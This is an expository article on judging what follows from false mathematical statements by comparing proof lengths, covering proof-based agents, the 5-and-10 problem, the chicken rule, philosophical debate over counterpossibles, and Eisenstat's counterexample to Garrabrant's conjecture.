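# Comparing proof lengths to judge what would follow from a false mathematical statement

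## Proofs from false premises, and agents that choose by proof

Comparing proof lengths is a proposed way to judge what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The idea took its present form in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley whose members wanted an exact definition of a good decision. A deterministic program choosing between two actions takes exactly one, so the sentence "the program takes the other action" is false. But judging whether the program chose well requires some view of what the other action would have led to. Ordinary logic is little help, because a disprovable statement implies every other statement. The researchers hoped that the lengths of the proofs would provide information that their existence alone does not.

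### What would follow from a falsehood

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. For example, someone who knows the definition of a prime but has not tried any divisions can be unsure whether 8,051 is prime. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that someone may have a program's full source code and a complete grasp of logic, and still be unsure what the program will return.

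8,051 is not prime, since it equals 83 × 97, but people can still talk about what would be true if it were. "If 8,051 were prime, 83 would not divide it" sounds right, while "If 8,051 were prime, 83 would divide it" sounds wrong. A claim about what would be true if a logically false statement were true is a *logical counterfactual*, which philosophers call a "counterpossible". Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the claim that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One can picture how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and the picture seems to stay sensible even if somebody proved that P ≠ NP.

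Some philosophers hold that every counterfactual with an impossible premise is true, so such sentences cannot differ in truth. *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, argues against this view with two examples. The first is that if an algorithm could decide first-order logic, an algorithm could also decide which programs halt. The second has the same impossible premise but concludes that an algorithm could decide which statements of arithmetic are true. The writer argues that the second is false, because arithmetical truth stands far higher than first-order logic in the usual ranking of undecidable problems.

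The "if … then" of formal logic cannot express distinctions of this sort. It is *material implication*, written φ → ψ, which is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. A false φ therefore makes φ → ψ true whatever ψ is. Logic teachers warn students that the arrow does not exactly capture the English phrase, as in the course notes *Paradoxes of Material Conditional* (2002).

What holds for truth here also holds for proof. Suppose that someone has *refuted* φ, which means proving ¬φ ("not φ"). A proof of φ → ψ then needs only a few more lines:

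1. Assume φ.
2. Then "φ or ψ" is true, since one true half is enough.
3. But ¬φ is a theorem, so the true half must be ψ.
4. Hence φ → ψ.

These lines work for any ψ, so replacing ψ with ¬ψ gives a proof of φ → ¬ψ. Logicians use the name *explosion* for the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Once we have proved that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the sensible sentence about 8,051 and the silly one are both theorems. Apart from the space it takes to write ψ, no implication from a refuted φ needs a proof much longer than the refutation.

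### Peano Arithmetic and what it cannot prove

Proof lengths are defined relative to a fixed set of axioms. The usual choice is *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, which cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, written as a string of symbols, in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. Its length is the number of symbols in the string. A computer can check whether a string is a proof, and it can search for proofs by going through all strings in order of length. We write d_PA(φ) for the length of the shortest proof of φ from PA, which is infinite if no proof exists. "PA proves φ" means that there is a proof of φ from the axioms of PA.

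PA is a theory of numbers, but any string of symbols can be coded as a number, so PA can express facts about programs and about its own proofs. If a program halts with a given output, PA proves that it does. The proof can list every step of the program's run, so it may be very long when the program runs for a long time. For some programs that run forever, however, PA cannot prove that they do.

Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence stating that PA proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* implies that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), the theorem covers every consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic. Most mathematicians believe Con(PA) anyway, but a reasoner limited to PA cannot rule out that PA proves 0 = 1.

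By *Löb's theorem*, PA proves a sentence of the form "if S is provable in PA, then S" only when it also proves S. This is surprising, as an essay in the journal Inference notes, because the axioms are true and so is whatever follows from them, so one might expect PA to prove every sentence of that form. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is refutable, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

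Löb's theorem can also be used to show that proofs exist. To show that S has a proof in PA, it is enough to prove within PA that if S has a proof, then S is true. For most sentences, this is no easier than proving S directly. It is easy when S is about a program that acts on the proofs it finds, because the existence of a proof then changes what the program does.

### An agent that searches for proofs

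A *proof-based agent* is a program that picks its action by searching for proofs of "if I do a, the outcome is u". Soares and Fallenstein give a compact version. Write A() for the action that the agent's program returns and E() for the outcome that the environment's program returns. The agent has the source code of both, and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best one, o.
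2. Go through the actions. For each action a, ask whether PA proves "A() = a → E() = o".
3. At the first action for which the answer is yes, return that action and stop.
4. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the actions again.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the first action on the list.

Step 2 has no time limit, so the agent needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they offer the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best action rather than as something to run.

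The design is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where it sits in the environment. Suppose it plays one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies always act alike, so neither can get 3. When the agent considers the next outcome, 2, it learns that PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2", and it cooperates without needing a separate way to recognise its copy.

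The algorithm can choose the wrong action when PA proves that some action will not be taken. Soares and Fallenstein consider an environment where the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and use the algorithm to find the best action available to a program that always plays Low. PA proves A() ≠ Med, so by explosion it also proves "A() = Med → E() = 3". If the search reaches Med before High, the algorithm selects Med as the best action, although Med yields 2.

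### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can reason wrongly about its own actions in the same way. In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, model the world as a program U() that returns the amount the agent takes. Their agent spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y" in which x is greater than y, rather than going through outcomes from best to worst. If it finds such a proof, it takes the 5 dollars. Otherwise it takes the 10.

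If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5 dollars, even though one would expect the search to fail because 10 is more than 5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent, given enough time, finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5 dollars.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, as a material implication with a false premise.
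4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of the two programs, and PA can reproduce it.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

P is true and has a valid proof, but that proof is spurious. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of "if I do a, the outcome is u", where the statement is true only because the agent does not do a. The agent leaves the 10 dollars because it has proved that taking them would bring it nothing, and it can prove this because it leaves them. Demski and Garrabrant add that further learning or thought does not correct the mistake.

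The derivation depends on how the agent searches. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a variant in which the agent looks for a proof about each action separately (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents are attempts to formalise). For this variant, the Löbian argument also requires PA to prove that if a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" exists, the agent finds it before any proof that gives the 10-dollar bill another value. PA cannot always prove this, since otherwise it could also prove by the same argument that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

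### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published a repair that Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some particular action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. This is the *chicken rule*, named after Slepnev's phrase about playing chicken with the universe. If the check finds no such proof, the agent looks up the provable payoff of each action and chooses the action with the highest.

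Slepnev proved that this works for another puzzle, and the proof carries over to the two bills. If PA proved "A() ≠ 10", the agent would take the 10 dollars, making the statement false. Assuming PA proves only truths, it therefore cannot prove "A() ≠ 10". Nor can it prove the spurious "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The code of U() yields a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and since the payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, the two implications together would prove "A() ≠ 10". The agent can therefore find only the payoffs 5 for the small bill and 10 for the large one.

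This argument depends partly on the oracle. PA proves the output of any ordinary program that halts, and a proof of "A() = 5" would give "A() ≠ 10". An agent that consults a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, so PA cannot settle its action by writing out the run. An agent without an oracle can get similar protection by limiting the length of the proofs it looks for. PA then proves which action the agent takes, but only with proofs longer than the limit.

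Searching outcomes from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm does, has much the same effect when the agent reasons about itself. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, explosion would give a proof that this action leads to the best outcome. The search would then stop at the first outcome. The agent would either take the action PA had ruled out, which is impossible if PA proves only truths, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen shows that, in his model, starting every action's search with the best outcome is the only search order that guarantees the best result.

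He is not satisfied with the rule, however. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Agents with the rule also still misjudge their options in some decision problems.

### Why provability is too coarse

The chicken rule keeps the agent from ever reasoning from a premise that PA refutes, but it doesn't explain what would follow from such a premise. The forum post *Third-person counterfactuals* has a definition with the same gap. It says that an action leads to an outcome only if the implication is provable and "the agent does not take this action" is not. For the program that always plays Low, this definition gives no answer about Med or High. The writer finds this reasonable because the formulas alone do not show where the agent appears in the environment. Giving no answer is certainly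 better than giving a wrong one. But anyone who looks at the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's example can say that Med would have yielded 2, and the same policy would give no answer about anything that would follow if 8,051 were prime.

Probabilities alone do not solve this problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take.

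Proof length is a natural next thing to try, because equally provable theorems can have proofs of different lengths. The statement "if 8,051 were prime, 83 would not divide it" follows almost immediately from the definition of a prime. The opposite statement, "if 8,051 were prime, 83 would divide it", has no such short proof. Together the two statements refute the premise, so proving the second takes nearly all the work of showing that 8,051 is not prime.

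In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader suggested counting an implication P → Q as silly if ¬P, or Q, had a strictly shorter proof than P → Q itself. Someone replied that one can tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the test into Löbian traps. Any argument that the agent behaves well would then depend on the details of the order in which proofs come up. They added that nobody knew how to reason formally about those details.

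Spurious proofs can also be short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes a version of the 5-and-10 problem in which the program that pays out 10 dollars first runs a long, complicated computation. The natural proof that the larger sum is better has to deal with that computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof in favour of the 5 dollars can ignore it and stays about the same length. Demski and Garrabrant report the same pattern. An agent that tries short proofs first gets the plain problem right, but it can fail when the world behaves the same way but is harder to predict.

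So an agent that simply trusts the shortest proof it finds is not safe. Scott Garrabrant's 2015 conjecture about much shorter proofs instead compares the shortest proof of φ → ψ with the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, and it applies only when their lengths differ greatly.

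## Garrabrant's conjecture about much shorter proofs

Garrabrant made the conjecture at a decision theory workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held on 4–6 May 2015. He proposed that, for any two sentences φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a *legitimate counterfactual consequence* of φ. By this he meant that ψ would really follow if φ were true, not just that the implication is provable. This test is the *proof-length criterion*.

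Most people at the workshop felt that the conjecture had to be wrong. They repeatedly failed to find a good counterexample and began calling it the "trolljecture". *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, a later forum post that tries to repair it, describes it as an attempt to justify some logical counterfactuals. It covers only some because Garrabrant offered a sufficient condition, not a definition. The conjecture doesn't determine whether ψ follows when the two proofs have similar lengths or when neither implication has a proof.

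### Three terms without definitions

The conjecture is informal in three places, and Garrabrant had a reason for each.

Garrabrant could not define "legitimate counterfactual consequence", since a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory and logical uncertainty. He used the phrase for an intuitive concept and gave examples. One concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true. Any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be translated quickly into 3SAT, so a fast method for 3SAT would imply P = NP. Whether or not P equals NP, Garrabrant counts "P = NP" as a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast method" and does not count "P ≠ NP" as one.

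His other example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor put a large sum in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take a second, open box as well. Garrabrant considers "the closed box is empty" a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who in fact takes only one. Causal decision theorists object that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so no choice made now can change its contents. The concept behind the conjecture therefore depends on one side of an old dispute about rational choice being right.

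Garrabrant thought that most definitions of "much shorter" would be arbitrary and that the exact one would matter little. He considered a less arbitrary version, which states that there is some computable function f, perhaps required to be linear, such that the conjecture holds whenever the longer length exceeds f of the shorter one. No single example could refute this version. If someone found a φ and a ψ with proof lengths 50 and 10,000 and an obviously wrong verdict, a defender could answer that f(50) is larger than 10,000, and could treat any finite list of such examples in the same way. Garrabrant wanted one pair of sentences to be enough to refute the conjecture. He suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" for the time being and reconsidering if a counterexample turned up.

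This defence fails when one of the proof lengths is infinite. If φ → ψ has a proof and φ → ¬ψ has none, the gap is large for every choice of f.

Garrabrant deliberately named no proof system, which leaves the "length of the shortest proof" undefined. This was meant to prevent counterexamples that exploit the weakness of one particular system. Counting symbols instead of lines is less controversial. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) counts symbols on the grounds that a three-line proof is not usefully short if its first line would not fit on any physical computer.

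A short proof can still be very hard to find. For example, if a number N of several hundred digits is the product of two large primes, one of which ends in 7, then the statement "no factor of N between 1 and N ends in 7" is false. Writing down the two primes and multiplying them is enough to refute it. This refutation is short, but finding the primes may be beyond any existing computer. The criterion uses the length of the refutation, even though a reasoner's uncertainty depends largely on how hard it is to find.

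### What a large gap amounts to

Some simple bounds show what the criterion requires. Fix PA as the system and write d(φ) for d_PA(φ). Let c be the number of symbols needed for a few routine steps of logic. It grows with the lengths of φ and ψ, because those steps include writing them out, but it does not depend on how hard they are to prove.

Explosion gives an upper limit on both implications, since a refutation of φ yields either of them in a few more lines:

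- d(φ → ψ) ≤ d(¬φ) + c
- d(φ → ¬ψ) ≤ d(¬φ) + c

In the other direction, proofs of both implications together refute φ:

- d(¬φ) ≤ d(φ → ψ) + d(φ → ¬ψ) + c

Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime works this way. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (one more than the product of all numbers up to p) would be composite, because it is larger than p. But no number from 2 to p divides p! + 1, so it would have no prime factor other than itself, and would be prime. The proofs that p! + 1 would be composite and that it would be prime are both short, and together they make a short refutation of the assumption that p is the largest prime.

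Suppose that φ → ψ has a proof of 50 symbols, that φ → ¬ψ needs 10,000, and that c is 20. The bounds put the shortest refutation of φ between 9,980 and 10,070 symbols, which is about the length of the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. Someone who went through all proofs in order of length would learn almost at once that φ implies ψ, but would not learn that φ is false until around the time they reached the proof of φ → ¬ψ.

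The reasoning also works in reverse. If proving φ → ψ takes 50 symbols and the shortest refutation of φ takes 10,000, then proving φ → ¬ψ takes at least 9,930. So when the gap is wide, the criterion is equivalent to one that doesn't mention φ → ¬ψ: *φ → ψ has a proof much shorter than any refutation of φ*. With Garrabrant's provisional threshold of one half, the equivalence is only rough. For example, if the shortest proofs of φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ are 5,000 and 10,001 symbols long, the shortest refutation of φ could be anywhere from about 10,000 to about 15,000 symbols long.

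In this form the criterion resembles a suggestion from the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, which was to treat P → Q as silly if ¬P or Q has a shorter proof than the implication. Garrabrant's version requires the implication's proof to be much shorter than any proof of ¬P, and it drops the condition on Q. If ψ is an easy theorem, φ → ψ is easy to prove for every φ, so the easy truths of arithmetic still hold under any supposition that is hard to refute. This seems right, since 2 + 2 would still have been 4 if P = NP had been true. These easy truths also can't conflict with what φ itself easily implies, because a φ that quickly contradicted an easy theorem would have a short refutation.

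The 3SAT example gives the result Garrabrant wants. Textbooks contain a proof that a fast method for 3SAT implies P = NP. If P = NP, then "if 3SAT has a fast method, P ≠ NP" is false, so a system that proves only truths does not prove it. If P ≠ NP, a proof of that implication could be combined with the textbook proof to prove P ≠ NP, and decades of failed attempts suggest that any proof of P ≠ NP is long.

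The criterion also favours the right answer in the plain version of the 5-and-10 problem, where the code of U() gives a short proof that taking the 10 would bring 10. In cousin_it's version that proof is longer, and the difference in proof length can disappear.

If PA does not refute φ, d(¬φ) is infinite, and the last of the bounds implies that PA proves at most one of the two implications. So whenever PA proves φ → ψ, the length of φ → ¬ψ is infinite and the criterion applies, however long the proof of φ → ψ is. For irrefutable premises, the criterion therefore reduces to provable implication, which is the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals*. This is harmless when φ is true, because whatever a sound system proves from a truth is also true, but it is less obviously harmless when φ is false and PA cannot refute it. The sentence ¬Con(PA), which states that PA proves a contradiction,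 is an example if PA is consistent.

### Consequences without a gap

A reader objected in the comments that the converse of the conjecture looks badly wrong, using the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 as an example (the true product is 3276). If that equation held, one would expect 51 × 63 to change too, to 3063, which is 63 less than 3126. One would not expect the four-colour theorem to fail, because 52 and 63 have nothing to do with whether four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

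Proof lengths do not separate the two suggestions well. Multiplying out 52 × 63 refutes the premise in a few steps, and explosion then gives a short proof that some map needs five colours. A rule that accepted every implication with a short proof would therefore accept the failure of the four-colour theorem. Garrabrant's comparison avoids this because explosion gives an equally short proof that no map needs five colours, which leaves no gap between the proof lengths. But there is no large gap for 51 × 63 = 3063 either, since one subtraction derives it from the premise and one multiplication shows that it is false. So a consequence that seems legitimate can fail to meet the criterion.

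This doesn't refute the conjecture, because Garrabrant claimed only that a large gap is sufficient. But it limits how useful the conjecture would be if true. If a premise can be refuted in 300 symbols, neither implication needs a proof much longer than that, so the gap can be wide only for consequences that follow almost immediately. Most everyday examples of logical counterfactuals have premises with short refutations. An agent's choice is a more favourable case, because refuting "the program takes the other action" can require a very long proof if the program deliberates at length.

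The same reader wondered whether one could explain "legitimate counterfactual consequence" as a practical notion, tied to a decision-making algorithm. Evidence for the conjecture would then depend less on intuitions about multiplication and more on whether an agent that relied on the criterion made good decisions.

### Whether there is a fact to track

The conjecture presupposes that some things would follow from a false φ and others would not, and philosophers disagree about this. In Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true. *Counterpossibles* compares this with the claim that all the zebras in the author's office are wearing pants, which is true if the office contains no zebras. Kocurek, the author,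 calls the view that all conditionals with an impossible A are trivially true *vacuism*, and the view that some are false *nonvacuism*.

Lewis had a short argument for vacuism about premises that logic refutes. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the view and spells the argument out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that logic proves ¬φ.
2. By explosion, it also proves φ → ψ, for any ψ.
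3. If φ were true, φ would be true.
4. If something would be true, then whatever logically follows from it would be true as well.
5. So if φ were true, ψ would be true.

Anyone who accepts Garrabrant's criterion can accept step 3, since φ → φ has a very short proof, but would dispute step 4. A short deduction from a consequence of φ usually leads to another statement that meets the criterion. The deduction in step 2 is about as long as the refutation of φ, so its conclusion need not meet the criterion. However, enough short deductions in a row also lead to the refutation, so the conclusions must stop being legitimate somewhere along the chain, and a vague phrase like "much shorter" does not specify where.

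Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, also reject step 4, but for a different reason. Step 4 would make any contradiction counterfactually imply every other contradiction. They think it is wrong that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. On their account, deduction is still safe when the premise is possible.

The main evidence for nonvacuism comes from pairs of sentences in which one seems true and the other false. The best-known pair is due to Daniel Nolan and concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It sounds true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. Vacuists have to count both sentences as true.

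Williamson admits that such examples are appealing and attributes this to people's habit of treating "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" as incompatible whenever B and C are. He considers the habit reliable when A is possible but misleading when A is impossible. He points to a similar mistake with "every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false although there are no golden mountains to make it false. Kocurek doubts that this explains every case, because many philosophers still judge such conditionals false when they know that the premise is impossible, yet have no inclination to reject general statements about things that do not exist.

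A vacuist can accept everything the bounds above establish about proof lengths. Williamson separates whether a conditional is true from how informative it is. He holds that "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but that Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem, since one would first have to establish it. A proof of the corresponding material implication is nearly a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because all that remains is to show that 2 + 2 is not 5. The implication to "2 + 2 is 4" can be proved in a line or two. Garrabrant would take this gap as a sign of what really follows, whereas a vacuist could use it to explain why one conditional seems much more acceptable than the other while holding that both are true.

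Both sides can appeal to mathematical practice. Williamson argues that in Euclid's proof a mathematician may properly say both that p! + 1 would be prime if p were the largest prime and that it would be composite, and that nonvacuists have trouble making both claims true. Nonvacuists answer, as Kocurek reports, that speakers hold the facts of mathematics fixed while giving a proof but need not do so elsewhere. They can give the same reply to another of Williamson's arguments. Someone who wrote 11 as the sum of 5 and 7 seems to be wrong to say "if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer". But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more such steps give 0 = 1. The speaker, who gave zero right answers, would then have given one. A nonvacuist can object that ordinary arithmetic need not still hold if 5 + 7 is 13.

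The proof-length criterion doesn't settle either example, because both premises have short refutations. It therefore offers little help with the sentences that philosophers argue about most.

Nonvacuists have trouble saying which conditionals are false. The usual method adds *impossible worlds* to Lewis's theory and looks at the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, where the premise holds. Berto and colleagues put almost no restrictions on these impossible worlds. Their smallest example links the actual world to a single impossible world where a contradiction A is true and B is not, which makes "if A were true, B would be true" false. They could equally well have made B true in that world. The example shows that a conditional of this kind can coherently be false, but it doesn't determine which ones are.

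Definite answers require a measure of how near an impossible world is. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed to start by counting the sentences in each world that conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that such counting gives a useful measure, particularly when the worlds contain infinitely many sentences. More recently, *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) argues that existing theories lump together metaphysical impossibilities, such as water not being H₂O, and outright contradictions, and it separates them by dividing worlds into two classes. Proof length would allow finer distinctions, since two statements that PA refutes can have refutations of vastly different lengths.

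One of the positions between the two camps suits Garrabrant's examples rather well. Barbara Vetter argues that conditionals with impossible premises can differ in truth when people read them as claims about what the evidence supports, but that they are all trivially true when read as claims about the circumstances. Kocurek illustrates the two readings with a detective who has narrowed a crime down to Jones and Smith and then learns that Smith was abroad. Asked why she brought both men in, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." This is true as a report of what her evidence supported, but false as a claim about the circumstances of the crime, because Smith would still have been abroad. "If I take both boxes, the closed box is empty" is also most convincing as a statement about evidence. If proof lengths track anything, it may be what a reasoner with limited powers of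 deduction has grounds to expect. Williamson's defence of vacuism is mainly about the circumstantial reading, so he need not object to this.

Kocurek judges the arguments on both sides inconclusive. Calling the matter subjective does not settle it either, as Demski and Garrabrant recognise. An agent choosing between two bills still has to compare them. A single pair of φ and ψ is enough to refute the conjecture if their proof lengths differ greatly and hardly anyone would accept the resulting verdict. Sam Eisenstat found such a pair, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it.

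## Eisenstat's consistency counterexample

Eisenstat's example is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take either 5 dollars or a bet that pays 10 dollars if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so the bet would have paid 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes the bet, it gets nothing, and PA does not prove the opposite. The proof-length criterion therefore gives the wrong verdict.

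### The two programs

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the example as two programs. U() returns the payoff:

- If A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10.
- If A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0.
- If A() is anything else, return 5.

A() returns the agent's action:

- If PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1.
- Otherwise, return 2.

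A is a proof-based agent that searches only for a proof that action 1 leads to 10. It needs no other search because action 2 always leads to 5. A's code refers to its own output, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own source code. Both programs need a halting oracle, but PA can still express the two conditions and prove statements about them.

A returns 2 and U returns 5. Suppose that PA proved "A() = 1 → U() = 10". A would then return 1. A proof is a finite string that PA can check, so PA would prove that the search succeeds and that A() = 1. It would therefore prove U() = 10, and since U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, it would also prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent. So the search fails and A returns 2.

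Let φ be "A() = 1" and ψ be "U() = 0". Since φ is false, the question is what U() would have returned if φ had been true. Anyone who believes that PA is consistent can see from the code of U that the answer is 10.

### Why PA proves that the bet pays nothing

Eisenstat's proof starts from the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. Call this assumption χ, and let T be the theory that results from adding χ to PA as an axiom. T proves each of the following steps:

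1. If PA were inconsistent, U would return 0 after action 1. By assumption it does not return 0, so PA is consistent.
2. A returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can check that proof. So PA also proves that A's search succeeds, and hence that A() = 1.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves U() = 10. So PA proves both halves of χ.
5. Since PA is consistent and proves χ, it does not prove ¬χ. Adding χ to PA therefore produces no contradiction, which means that T is consistent.

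T proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to T as well as PA, because T adds only one axiom to PA (the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* give the exact conditions). So T is inconsistent, which means PA refutes χ. Since χ is the statement that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0, PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

Eisenstat notes that Löb's theorem can also be used to get this result. One such argument starts by supposing that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and that A() = 1. Since A returned 1, PA also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". U cannot return both 0 and 10, so PA proves A() ≠ 1. But by step 3 it also proves A() = 1. PA is therefore inconsistent, so U returns 0. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that "A() = 1 → U() = 0" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the implication itself.

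This proof is spurious, since the implication holds only because A does not return 1. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, the chicken rule prevents such proofs by ensuring that PA never refutes the supposed action. The rule would not help here, because the spurious proof exists even though PA does not refute A() = 1.

### Why PA does not prove the opposite

A *model* of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA are true. Everything PA proves is true in every model, so if a sentence is false in at least one model, PA does not prove it.

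The ordinary natural numbers are one model of PA. Because PA does not prove Con(PA), there is also a model in which ¬Con(PA) is true. It contains all the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than any of them. One of these extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element does not code a real proof, since a real proof is a finite string and its code is an ordinary number. The axioms of PA do not rule such elements out. Yan Sheng explains why a closely related case, a theory that proves its own inconsistency, is not a contradiction in terms.

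In this second model it is true that PA proves everything, including "A() = 1 → U() = 10". The code of A then makes A() = 1 true in the model, and the code of U makes U() = 0 true. So "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0" is false there, which means PA does not prove it. The shortest proof of φ → ψ has some finite length, while φ → ¬ψ has no proof, so its length is infinite. However "much shorter" is defined, the criterion implies that A would have received 0.

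Even more oddly, the criterion implies that PA would have been inconsistent if A had chosen the bet. This is because PA proves that A() = 1 implies that PA is inconsistent, and does not prove that A() = 1 implies that PA is consistent. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, then A() = 1, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything and A's search would succeed. "A() = 1" and "¬Con(PA)" are therefore equivalent in PA, so the premise "A() = 1" is false, but PA cannot refute it. For such premises, the criterion accepts every implication that PA proves.

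Eisenstat considers both verdicts wrong, but his argument doesn't require certainty that A would have received 10. Someone might prefer to divide their confidence between 0 and 10, but he argues that it would still be surprising if the right account of counterfactuals assigned certainty to 0, the less intuitive answer.

A defender of the conjecture could appeal to Garrabrant's reason for not naming a proof system. Garrabrant wanted to exclude examples in which PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ, but a stronger system has a very short one, and that short proof is the reason people reject ψ. This description fits Eisenstat's example fairly well, since PA+Con(PA) proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" in a few lines. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* later bases its repair on such additional axioms.

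### Limiting the length of the search

Eisenstat also gives a version in which PA proves both implications. A now searches only proofs of at most n symbols, returning 1 if it finds a proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10" and 2 otherwise. U stays the same. The limit makes A an ordinary program that halts. A still returns 2, so U returns 5 without having to determine whether PA is consistent.

PA can now refute φ by writing out A's entire run. By explosion, it also proves φ → ¬ψ. Any such proof has to be long, however:

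1. Suppose that "A() = 1 → U() = 10" had a proof of n symbols or fewer.
2. A would find the proof and return 1.
3. PA would prove A() = 1 by writing out the run, and would then prove U() = 10.
4. It would follow in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

So every proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10" has more than n symbols. The formula φ → ¬ψ is the weaker statement "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". But U can return only 0 or 10 after action 1, so adding a few lines to a proof of the weaker statement proves the stronger one. Every proof of the weaker statement therefore also has about n symbols or more.

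The misleading implication, "A() = 1 → U() = 0", has a much shorter proof. The earlier argument works almost unchanged, but step 2 is now the claim that PA has a proof of at most n symbols. The argument uses only the fact that a successful search by A would have found a proof, and never carries out the search. A larger n therefore lengthens the argument only because n takes more symbols to write. Eisenstat gives the length as *O*(log n), meaning that for large n it is at most a fixed multiple of log n.

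Let n be 1,000,000. The notation matters because the most basic way to write this number in PA is a zero with a million "successor" symbols in front of it. With addition and multiplication, we can instead build it from 1 by doubling 19 times and adding 1 where needed, which takes fewer than 200 symbols.

Eisenstat does not calculate the fixed multiple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the proof of the misleading implication mentions n 100 times and otherwise takes 50,000 symbols:

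| Search limit n | Symbols needed to write n | Proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 0" | Proof of "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | fewer than 200 | at most 70,000 | about 1,000,000 or more |
| 1,000,000,000 | fewer than 300 | at most 80,000 | about 1,000,000,000 or more |

Both rows easily satisfy Garrabrant's provisional standard of "half as long". If the real proof were much longer than 50,000 symbols, a larger n would offset the extra length.

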